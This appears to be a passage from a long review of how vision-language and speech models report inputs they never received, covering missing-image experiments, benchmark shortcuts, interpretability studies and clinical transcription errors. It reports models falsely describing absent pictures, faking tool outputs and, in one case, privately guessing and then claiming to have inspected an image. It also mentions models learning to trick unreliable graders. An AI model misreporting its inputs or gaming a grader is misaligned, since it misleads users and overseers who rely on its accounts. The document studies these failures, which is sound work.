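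The correct response is also easier to define than it is for an altered picture. The only observation a model with no picture can accurately report is that the picture is missing. If it describes the picture anyway, it is falsely reporting an observation, even if its guess happens to be right.

The wording of the question still matters. The question "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray and that it shows a broken bone. The answer reflects what the model expects after reading the question, which may differ a lot from what it expects of chest X-rays in general.

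### Descriptions of missing pictures

The fracture question is one of 200 that Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues used in *Mirage* (2026). The questions cover 20 subjects, including medical scans, birds, handwriting, licence plates and paintings, and the researchers sent them to models without any pictures. GPT-5 judged the answers, counting an answer as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned a missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty.

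Leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers then told each model to base its statements on the visual evidence, an instruction of a kind common in tests of vision-language models. With this instruction, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. It seems to have acted as one more sign that a picture had been supplied, instead of leading the models to detect that it was missing.

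Many of the answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and a crowd as 98 people. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with features that belong to that tissue. When three models were asked to identify the same missing object in the sky, one said Saturn, another Mars and the third the Moon.

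A model that hasn't seen a licence plate has a prior spread over millions of possible numbers, but it states one as firmly as if it had read the plate. Asking again would probably expose the invention, because the model would probably give a different number. Asking again seldom exposes a wrong count of a dog's legs, because the model strongly expects four and usually repeats that answer.

The 60% figure only roughly measures how often models invent a picture, because a short, confident answer counts as a mirage even if it describes nothing. A long description of an imaginary scan also doesn't count if it includes a note of doubt.

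Asadi and colleagues also found fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than through their developer interfaces. The apps lost this advantage when a question began with the false line "Number of attachments: 1". A real system might produce a similar line after a failed upload.

### Why the imaginary scans showed disease

In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they had not attached: chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and photographs of moles. They made each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but diseases were more common overall. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

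A prior based on how common these diseases are in the population would produce far more normal results. But the model learned about scans from text, and people usually write about a scan because it shows something wrong. Case reports, textbooks and exam questions are mostly about disease. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the moles people photograph is a melanoma, but 1 in 4 of the mole photographs discussed in the training text shows one. A model that has learned the second figure will predict such text well but greatly overestimate the danger to the person asking. Brewer and Treyens's visitors had learned about offices by being in them, which gave them a much more representative sample.

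Asadi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their prompt also encouraged the model to name a disease by asking for a "final diagnosis", and it falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would invent a disease without that encouragement. Other wording can lead a model to describe a healthy patient. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a missing chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, it reported clear lungs and a heart of normal size, in the format of a radiologist's report. If the patient was ill, this could be just as harmful as a false alarm.

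### Benchmark scores without the pictures

To measure how well a model understands pictures, developers usually use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the pictures. On average, the models' accuracy without pictures was 70% to 80% of their accuracy with them. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

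The paper also reports how many questions three models answered correctly without pictures on three benchmarks. MicroVQA is about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM is about medicine, and MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects. Each table cell shows accuracy without pictures, then with them.

| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44%, 62% | 44%, 66% | 48%, 76% |
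| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45%, 64% | 49%, 66% | 50%, 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32%, 69% | 38%, 78% | 45%, 81% |

Some of the accuracy without pictures is luck, since MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer five options and random guessing would score 20%. Adding the pictures raised scores by 17 to 40 points. Asadi and colleagues write that every model scored more without pictures than it gained from them, but by these counts that is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

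Still, the models did much better than chance without any pictures. Some questions include a patient's history, which may be enough to suggest the diagnosis. Others have wrong options that are easy to rule out. The benchmarks are public, so the models may also have been trained on some of the questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures, which suggests it had learned something about those tests. Careful design doesn't fully prevent the problem. MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that text-only models could answer, but the three models still answered nearly half of the remaining questions without pictures.

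The researchers then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without its picture. This eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark. Some of the removed questions probably did need a picture, because if three models guess at random among five options, there is a 49% chance that at least one will be right.

The remaining questions are a harder test of whether a model uses the picture, because a model that repeats the answer it gave without pictures will always be wrong. The three models still scored 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro, but only 15% to 23% on MicroVQA, about the same as random guessing. The remaining questions may be more difficult, but the MicroVQA scores suggest that these models often got little information from the microscope images, although their original scores of 62% to 69% looked respectable.

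### Better answers when not told to guess

A mirage could be just the model's best guess, worded as an observation. If so, a model should do equally well when told to guess, because it has the same information either way. Asadi and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and instructing it to make its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. In MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of the 30 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

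Their explanation is that the model reasons cautiously from the text when it is told to guess, and otherwise draws on subtler patterns in the questions. The original wording may also have been closer to what the model had seen in training, which would have helped it recall answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it involved only one model. Researchers often check benchmarks for questions that don't need a picture by telling a model to guess, but this method apparently misses some of them.

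### The text-only model that beat radiologists

A model can score well on a benchmark of questions about images without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues took a small version of Qwen2.5, a language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it outscored the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to features of the X-rays.

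The model could not have read an X-ray, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. The radiologists had the X-rays but had not studied 100,000 examples of the questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about their skill. The model would not help a patient whose case did not come from the benchmark.

A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can interpret chest X-rays. But some of the vision-language models may have used the images to get their scores, since they had not had the same training on the benchmark's questions.

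### Rewarding models for admitting that something is missing

Models can learn to report that an input is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes pre-release tests comparing the reasoning version of GPT-5 with the earlier o3. OpenAI removed all images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It also gave the models web-browsing tasks with broken tools and coding tasks with obstacles. The table shows the share of responses classified as deceptive.

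| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In some tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. In others, it removed important content from the user's request, such as an image. Some coding tasks required network access or hardware that the model did not have.

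This training may have undone an effect of earlier training. OpenAI notes that models can learn to be overconfident or to trick an unreliable grader when doing so earns a reward. If a grader expects an answer about a chart that was never supplied, the model can earn the reward only with a confident guess.

The tests closely resemble the training, so the improvement may be narrower than it looks. On AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions with no proper answer or missing necessary information, the rate at which the model abstained rose only from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

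### Missing files and unavailable tools

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses the term *input hallucination* for false claims that a model makes about its own inputs or tools. The company tested for it with two sets of 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set lacked necessary context. They might mention a missing attachment, contain a template with an unfilled blank, or refer to an earlier conversation that never took place. Prompts in the second set requested tasks that the model didn't have the tools to do, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database.

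*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card, gives the results from Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 93.8% of cases with missing context and 84.8% of cases with unavailable tools. The best earlier scores were 80.8%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 61.8%, by Claude Haiku 4.5, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 26.0% when it lacked a tool, but Anthropic had selected prompts on which it tended to invent things, so the test makes it look worse than an ordinary selection would.

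The chart's caption calls these figures hallucination rates, which would make Mythos Preview the worst model instead of the best. *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that this is a labelling error. That is almost certainly right, because Anthropic's text states that Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate in both tests. The news story *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives that later model's scores as 91.8% for missing context and 89.5% for unavailable tools, but then mistakenly describes Anthropic's hallucination rates as around 90%.

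Anthropic also read the conversations and found that earlier models had often written out a fake command and result, as if a tool had run. A user could easily mistake this for a record of real work. Mythos Preview consistently stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

Anthropic's later system cards don't give comparable figures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, does not list the 500-prompt tests among its honesty evaluations, and neither do two later cards. Those two report a score from simulated conversations in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour. The score covers invented or seriously misrepresented files, tool results and user messages, so it also includes errors about inputs the model did receive. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a slightly worse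 score than for earlier models, but the difference was within the expected noise. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports significantly less input hallucination than in previous models.

### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5 invented answers about missing charts in 9% of OpenAI's tests, but it was among the models that averaged over 60% in *Mirage*. Several differences between the tests could contribute to the gap. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to report the kind of missing input used in its tests. Asadi and colleagues covered a much wider range of subjects and tested some models with little or no reasoning as well as with more. They also counted every answer without a caveat, whereas OpenAI counted answers classified as deceptive.

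The prompts differ too. A blank in a template shows that something is missing, and a request to run code gives a model reason to check whether it has a tool for that. With "Identify the bird species in this photograph," the only clue is that no photograph is attached. In training, a request like this almost always comes with a picture, so a model may strongly expect one to be there and also have expectations about what it shows.

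Some of the gap probably reflects real progress, since Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are newer than the models in *Mirage*. But no one has published their results on the *Mirage* questions, so Anthropic's 93.8% doesn't show that newer models describe missing pictures only 6% of the time.

### Deception or a failure to notice

OpenAI counts a response as deception when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. By this definition, a model that writes "the chart shows a steady rise" without having received a chart is deceptive, whether or not it has detected that the chart is missing. A lie in the ordinary sense would require the model to believe there was no chart.

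In the *Mirage* results, the models mostly seem not to have noticed that the pictures were missing. In their written reasoning, they described the missing pictures in the same way as real ones and based their answers on those descriptions. GPT-5.1's answers also changed when the researchers told it that the picture was missing, as one would expect if it had not already taken this into account. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out information that affects its answer.

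"Deception" fits some other cases better. Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 5's behaviour during training and found that it sometimes invented missing inputs instead of saying they were missing. In one example, the model had to work out how a flat pattern, or net, would fold into a cube, but it couldn't see the pattern clearly. In its private reasoning, it called the puzzle "a classic problem", noted that the usual answer was B and settled on B, describing this as a guess. It then told the user that, "looking at the net", only one option kept the diagonals consistent.

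Anthropic also looked for such mismatches inside Mythos 5.1, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. It found cases in which the model made something up and its internal activity seemed to represent that it had done so. These cases came from conversations that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common the pattern is. Anthropic had warned in the Mythos Preview card that such tools can themselves invent details.

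## What the model encodes when its answer is wrong

When a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it may have failed to encode the fifth leg, or it may have encoded the leg but still answered four. A sharper image or a better vision encoder helps only in the first case. Answers alone can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have started to measure what the model encodes between receiving the image and answering.

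### Looking for the blue in a blue banana

Suppose a model answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in a picture. Researchers can use *probing* to check whether the model encoded the blue. They run the model on many pictures, save the vectors from one layer, and train a small classifier to name the object's colour from those vectors. If this probe names colours correctly for new pictures, the vectors contain the colour, although the model may not use it. A probe can also learn patterns of its own, so *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) recommends comparing its accuracy with that on a control task.

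Researchers can also estimate which answer would score highest at each layer. A model normally scores the possible next words only after its last layer, but applying the same scoring step to an earlier layer gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. For the banana, researchers compare the scores of "blue" and "yellow" at each layer and look for where one overtakes the other.

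*Activation patching* tests what causes the answer. Researchers run the model on the blue banana and on a yellow one, with the same question. They then repeat the blue run, but replace some of the vectors at one layer with those from the yellow run and let the later layers finish. If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", it depended on information in the vectors they replaced.

### Ten models and their colour errors

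Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used all of these methods on ten open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their pictures came from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025), which includes photographs of everyday objects in the wrong colour.

At the last layer, the seven smallest models favoured the colour in the picture for 58% to 96% of the 493 objects. That colour typically overtook the object's usual colour between 36% and 71% of the way through the network. How early this happened did not predict how often a model favoured the colour in the picture at the last layer.

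The researchers then compared the cases in which the pictured colour won (successes) with those in which the usual colour won (failures). They defined *encoding strength* as the distance between a model's vectors for the altered picture and its vectors for the ordinary one. Average encoding strength was not consistently higher in either group. Depending on the model, the average for successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for failures. Probes could detect the colour well above chance as early as a tenth of the way through every model, and their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to succeed or fail.

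Across the seven smallest models, encoding strength had a rank correlation of only 0.198 with the success rate, while the gap between the two colours' final scores had a correlation of 0.847. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models encode the colour but go wrong when choosing between it and the prior.

The comparisons within each model support this conclusion better than the correlations do. The researchers counted a success when the pictured colour had the higher final score, so the size of the gap was almost certain to correlate with the success rate. The low correlation for encoding strength comes from only seven models, whose vectors also differ greatly in scale.

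Some of the failures may have been correct answers, because the researchers identified failures from the scores of the two colour words rather than from the model's answers. By those scores, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 followed the picture for 58% of objects. When they checked its answers for 293 of the same 493 objects, 83.6% were correct. If many of the failures were in fact correct answers, it is less surprising that the model encoded the colour equally well in both groups.

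### What patching and steering add

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of the models on 100 pictures each, near the layer where the pictured colour overtook the usual one. Replacing the vectors of every token changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing only the last token's vector, where the model produces its answer, did so in at most 1% of cases, and replacing only those of the text tokens did so in at most 2%. Replacing only those of the image tokens had most of the full effect, so the colour information was still mainly in the image tokens at that depth.

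The 60% to 84% figure is weak evidence about why models make mistakes. Later layers work from the vectors they receive, so replacing all those vectors is much like showing the model a yellow banana, and "yellow" is then the right answer. Patching never changed an answer from the usual colour to the pictured one, but vectors from an ordinary banana contain no information about a blue one.

*Steering* tests more directly whether the model could have used the blue. It adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors for altered and ordinary pictures, then added it at every token while the model answered new questions. They also tried a more selective method that adjusts individual features within the vectors.

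In each of three models, the better steering method raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in InternVL2, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 87.4% as 14 wrong answers became right and 3 right answers became wrong. These figures come from the best layer for each model, so they may slightly overstate the gains. Steering helped most in early layers and had almost no effect near the layer where the two colours crossed over in InternVL2. If the models' only problem were a slight preference for the prior, steering towards the picture would probably have corrected more errors.

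### Redrawing the extra leg

A colour is easier to register than a number of legs. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that miscounts legs still encodes the extra one. They trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the model's last-layer vectors for the image tokens. The generator learned only from ordinary photographs, so it would be unlikely to draw a third leg on a bird unless the vectors encoded one.

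The researchers tried this with three small models on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues. The models' own counts were almost all wrong. Two people then counted the legs in the redrawn pictures and found the altered number in 93.4% of cases for one model and 97.8% for the other two. When pictures had altered colours, sizes or weights, the redrawn versions kept the change in 92% to 98% of cases.

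The last layer therefore still recorded the extra leg, but this doesn't show that the model had counted the legs. To answer the question, a model has to find the legs, count them and produce the right number word.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied these steps with random arrangements of stones on Go boards, which have no usual number of stones. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in pictures. When a board had 50 or more stones, the model never gave the right number. A probe could still find every stone in the vision encoder's output, even on boards with 120 stones.

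The model could also judge whether a board of 50 to 99 stones and a list of characters had the same number of items, with more than 70% accuracy where guessing would score 50%. Pang and colleagues conclude that it encoded a rough quantity but could not connect it to the number word. They found a similar problem in the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, along with some errors in the earlier steps. A model can therefore register every item and still miscount, even when there is no usual answer for it to give instead.

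### Looking for the number itself

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to read a number from 1 to 9 at the last token of the question. They applied the probes to errors in which two Qwen2.5-VL models had given the usual count for an altered picture. A probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8% of these errors by the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% of those by the 7-billion-parameter model. Later layers favoured the usual count.

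The correct number was clearly readable in roughly half of the errors, and this test did not find it in the rest. Even that share may be too high, because the altered animals always have exactly one extra leg. A probe could learn to recognise a strange-looking dog and output "five" without any information about the leg count.

Whatever the smaller model registered about the altered picture had little effect on its answer. Zhou and colleagues found that switching from the ordinary picture to the altered one raised the score of the true count, relative to the usual count, by an average of 0.301. These scores are natural logarithms, so the switch multiplied the odds of the true count by only about 1.35. In the Bayes' rule example, the picture of the dog multiplied the odds by 100.

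Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the parts in question was 35.2% higher when it counted correctly than when it was wrong, and Gemma-3-4B's was 19.6% higher. Easier pictures could produce both more attention and better answers, so the researchers increased attention to those parts in 14 models. With the best of 12 settings for each model, accuracy rose by an average of only 3.3 points, so too little attention seems to explain only some of the errors. *Seeing but Not Believing* likewise reports that models often attend to the relevant part of a picture and still answer wrongly.

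### When a model should ignore the picture

Models also make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues showed a model a watermelon with a red rind, told it to ignore the image and asked what colour the outside of a watermelon is. It answered "red", which suggests that it had registered the altered colour.

The researchers built a test of 3,049 altered pictures covering colour, number, size, weight and surroundings, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked each question twice, once telling the model to consider only the image and once telling it to ignore the image. A model passed if, both times, it gave the appropriate answer a higher probability than the competing one.

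The researchers also tried to improve the models in two ways. First, they fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 1,136 examples about surroundings. Second, they used the fine-tuned models to find a single direction in the vectors that could push answers towards the picture or the prior. The original models followed both instructions too rarely to reveal one. The researchers then applied this direction to the original models, removing the instructions and setting the direction by hand. The table gives averages for six models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters.

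| | Preferred the pictured answer when it was wanted | Preferred the usual answer when it was wanted | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Learned direction, no instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned models | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |

The first row implies that the instructions seldom changed which answer the original models preferred. They preferred the same answer under both instructions in about 85% of cases: the usual answer in 54% and the pictured answer in 31%.

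The models did better when a sentence replaced the picture. When they were told to rely on a statement such as "The horse has 5 legs", they preferred the stated answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours text, because the sentence states the answer, while the model has to work it out from the picture.

Fine-tuning on surroundings also helped with other subjects. The models passed nearly 80% of the colour tests afterwards, but improved much less on number and weight. If they could already count the legs but failed to use the result, learning to follow the picture should have helped with counting about as much as with colour. The smaller gain suggests that they often had no usable count. Even after fine-tuning, the models still preferred the usual answer under both instructions in about 36% of cases.

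The learned direction more than doubled the original models' pass rate, although the researchers needed the fine-tuned versions to find it. A random direction lowered the pass rate to 5.9%, so the improvement depended on which direction was used. Researchers can therefore partly control whether a model answers from the picture or from its prior. The result doesn't show that the model normally makes this choice along the learned direction, and someone still has to decide which setting a question needs.

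These pass rates also depend on lenient scoring, which compares only two candidate answers. When the models had to write the expected answer exactly, the original models passed 8.2% of the tests. Steering raised this to 17.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 35.9%.

### The parts of a model that supply the usual colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce an answer from the prior. They focused on *attention heads*, the small units in each layer that move information from one token to another.

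Five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters answered questions about the recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*. When shown a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry here?", the models were right at least 86% of the time. When asked "What color is a strawberry usually?" about the same picture, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time. Their accuracy on that second question was above 91% when the picture showed an ordinary red strawberry, so they could give the usual colour, but the recoloured picture often led them to a wrong answer.

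To find the heads involved, Lietzow and colleagues used only the 73 to 212 objects for which a model answered both questions correctly. They ran both questions on the same picture, copied the output of one head at a time between the runs, and checked whether the answer changed. Only 2.5% to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most were in the second half of the network. Some of these heads supported the answer the question called for, and others worked against it.

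Removing the supporting heads, between 8 and 24 in each model, changed 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. For example, the model's answer about the usual colour of strawberries changed to "blue". Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the picture by default, and from the prior only when these heads override that default.

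The heads seem to do more than handle colour words. A few late heads directly raise the score of a particular answer, but most affect which information reaches the later layers. A second search, using pictures of other oddities such as a snowplough clearing sand, found mostly the same supporting heads. Removing the heads from this search changed 38% to 59% of answers based on the prior and 4% to 14% of answers based on the picture. These rates are imprecise because each model had only 17 to 33 suitable pictures.

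Because the two runs differed only in the question, the heads may respond to the words "here" and "usually" rather than resolve a conflict between picture and memory. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this, and ran another version that kept the question the same and changed the picture. Removing the heads found this way changed 1.8% to 40.6% of answers about the picture. In three of the five models, removing them affected those answers more than answers about the usual colour. So in some models, following the picture also depends on particular heads and is less of a default than the main result suggests.

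Removing the heads would be a poor remedy for prior-driven reports. It makes the model less accurate on general questions, and Lietzow and colleagues did not test whether it would help a model count the legs of a five-legged dog.

### Why colour and counting give opposite results

Models seem to rely too much on the picture when shown recoloured strawberries and too little when shown altered animals. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because Li and colleagues found both patterns in the same six models with the same instructions. The models leaned towards the picture for colour and size, and towards the prior for number, weight and surroundings. The original models passed both instructions in 32.8% of colour tests but only 2.8% of number tests.

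The visual evidence is probably stronger for colour than for leg count. Almost any patch of a blue banana shows that it is blue, while an extra leg takes up little of the picture and changes the answer only if the model counts. The prior for colour is probably weaker too, because bananas can be green or brown and people paint many objects, whereas nearly every dog has four legs. By Bayes' rule, both differences should give the picture more influence over colour, although these studies did not measure how much each contributes.

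The wording of the question also matters. A question with "usually" is about general knowledge and one with "here" is about the picture, while "How many legs does this animal have?" is less explicit. But wording can't explain most of the difference, since models still gave the usual count when Li and colleagues told them to consider only the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried eight ways of asking three models for an object's colour, and the preferred answer stayed the same about 94% of the time.

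The papers by Nooralahzadeh's and Lietzow's teams disagree less than their titles suggest. Both used the same set of recoloured objects, and in both the models usually named the colour shown. Nooralahzadeh's team tried to explain the minority of cases in which the models named the object's usual colour instead, while Lietzow's team mainly examined questions for which the picture was misleading. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found that models already followed these recoloured pictures so often that pushing them further towards the picture had a negligible effect.

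Larger models did better in both studies. InternVL2 favoured the pictured colour for 58% of objects at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 26 billion. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% at 7 billion parameters to 96% at 72 billion. Larger models were also better at disregarding the picture when Lietzow and colleagues asked about the usual colour. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 17.7% at 3 billion parameters to 55.7% at 7 billion. So, at least for colour, larger models seem better at answering the question asked, rather than more inclined to favour either the picture or prior knowledge.

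That improvement may be slower for pictures than for text. In all three model families that Li and colleagues tested, the larger model had a bigger gap between its pass rates with sentences and with pictures. In Qwen3.5, for example, the gap grew from 18.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 55.8 at 9 billion.

### Detail that the model loses

Li and colleagues chose features that are easy to see, and their results don't extend to small print or a faint mark on a scan. Their redrawn pictures kept the animals' legs but lost fine texture. They also cite earlier work showing that vision encoders discard textures and small objects.

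Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* that a model has limited capacity for each image, so a wider view leaves less detail for each part. Their method of selecting closer views improved answers about high-resolution images, as one would expect if missing detail had caused some of the errors.

Evidence can also be weak in the vision encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probed the encoders of six models with 83 pictures that had barely affected the answers of one of them. The probes apparently did worse on these pictures than on a comparison set, where they scored 0.86 to 0.91.

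In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models often fail at tasks that depend on fine detail even when their internal vectors contain the necessary information. They blame training that focuses on turning visual information into text.

Both causes can operate in the same model. A finer image corrected Qwen3.8-27B's count of the wolf's legs but not its count of the Audi rings.

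### What small open models can show about the strongest ones

Researchers outside the AI companies can probe and patch only models whose weights are available. Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and some date from 2023. The researchers also usually required a short answer without written reasoning. The strongest commercial models make similar mistakes on altered pictures, but the cause may be different.

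The experiments show that a wrong report is poor evidence that a model failed to register something. This probably applies to stronger models too. In *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, probes could read directions from several vision encoders with 83% to 85% accuracy, but models lost the information when producing an answer. A workaround for this last step raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 76% to 100% on one simple task, so the model must have been able to get the necessary information from the picture. But the picture did not conflict with a strong prior, so the result is only indirect evidence about errors such as the four-legged answer.

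The specific percentages are much less likely to carry over. Even among small models, the number of important heads and the layers that determine the answer vary widely. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads shift attention between the image and the text depending on the question, while in PaliGemma they attend to the image regardless of the question but extract different information from it.

The companies that build the strongest models could run the same experiments on them. They would need to repeat the tests without the image. Otherwise, as *Seen but Unsaid* notes, probes and steering can make a model seem to rely on the image more than it does. If a probe still finds the "right" answer without the image, the answer must come from somewhere else, such as the wording of the question.

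## Errors in clinical, speech and document systems in use

Researchers designed most of the experiments described so far to provoke errors. Systems that write X-ray reports, speech transcripts and medical notes make similar errors on ordinary material, so studies of them give a better idea of how often the errors happen and what harm they could do. These studies seldom isolate the cause, because real scans and recordings differ in many ways at once.

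### Comparisons with scans the model never received

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and write that something is "unchanged" or "new". A model trained on their reports can use these words even when it has only one scan. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) gave the first clear account of this problem in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*. They searched about 227,000 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, and found that 76% contained at least one of 18 words such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". This slightly overestimates how many reports made comparisons, because a phrase like "bony change" can describe a single scan.

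In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of the reports a model wrote mentioned earlier reports it had never received. The researchers counted these mentions with a program that searches for set phrases. They then used the same program to delete sentences with such mentions from the training reports, and retrained the model. The false mentions fell by 99.8%, while a clinical accuracy score fell by 4.0%.

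The error almost disappeared when the researchers changed the training text, which is strong evidence that a learned expectation caused it. The 99.8% figure may be too high, because any wording the program missed would have stayed in the training reports and also been left out of the final count.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, left the comparisons in the training reports but also gave the model, MedGemma-4B, any earlier scans and other clinical details. When tested without any of this context, the model used comparison words in 10.7% of the findings it wrote and 25.8% of its impressions (a report's short conclusions). A version trained without the context used them in 22.9% and 43.8%. The model seems to have partly learned to make comparisons only when it has something to compare. These counts come from a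 word search, not from clinicians, and some of the 33 search terms, such as "increased", can describe a single scan.

Some of the patients had earlier scans, so "unchanged" may happen to be true, but the model did not compare the scans. A doctor who reads that a shadow on a lung is "stable" may decide not to investigate it. All were research models tested on archived scans, so the rates may not apply to products that hospitals use.

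### Speech in silence

OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper dates from 2022 and is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that one version, large-v3, gets about 4.6 million downloads a month. Whisper's encoder turns a recording into vectors, and its decoder, a language model, writes a transcript from them.

Koenecke et al. (2024) ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. As Zolkepli recounts, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers classed 38% of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they described violence. Speakers who paused for longer had more invented passages in their transcripts, so the errors affected people with aphasia more often.

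Recordings without speech make the error easy to count, because the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of quiet room noise, 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. If a lone full stop counts as output, the figure is 100% for all three. Other studies of the same version report very different rates. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports invented text for 86.9% of its clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Differences in the sounds used and in the rule for counting output probably explain much of the spread.

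Zolkepli ran large-v3 on 8,000 clips from each of several collections to see how often this happens in more natural recordings. A program flagged any transcript that repeated the same token at least six times in a row or contained words where a speech detector had found no speech.

| Recordings | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| YouTube clips with heavy background noise | 54.70% |
| Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
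| Podcasts and YouTube clips, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Company earnings calls | 0.39% |
| Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |

The podcast clips come from similar sources to the noisy YouTube clips, but someone had already cut out the parts without speech. A company that tested Whisper only on such clips would conclude that it almost never invents text. The table doesn't give a full error rate, because it includes some repetition errors and leaves out any invented sentence in the middle of real speech. No human checked the flagged transcripts.

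Zolkepli attributes the invented text to the decoder's prior, which determines the output when the audio contains little or no evidence of words. The inventions themselves support this explanation, since Whisper often writes "thank you for watching" or the Russian for "to be continued", which both sound like subtitles from online videos. On noisy real-world clips with no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of known inventions. Part of that list came from Whisper's own output on other recordings without speech, so the matches show that the model repeats certain phrases but don't show where it learned them.

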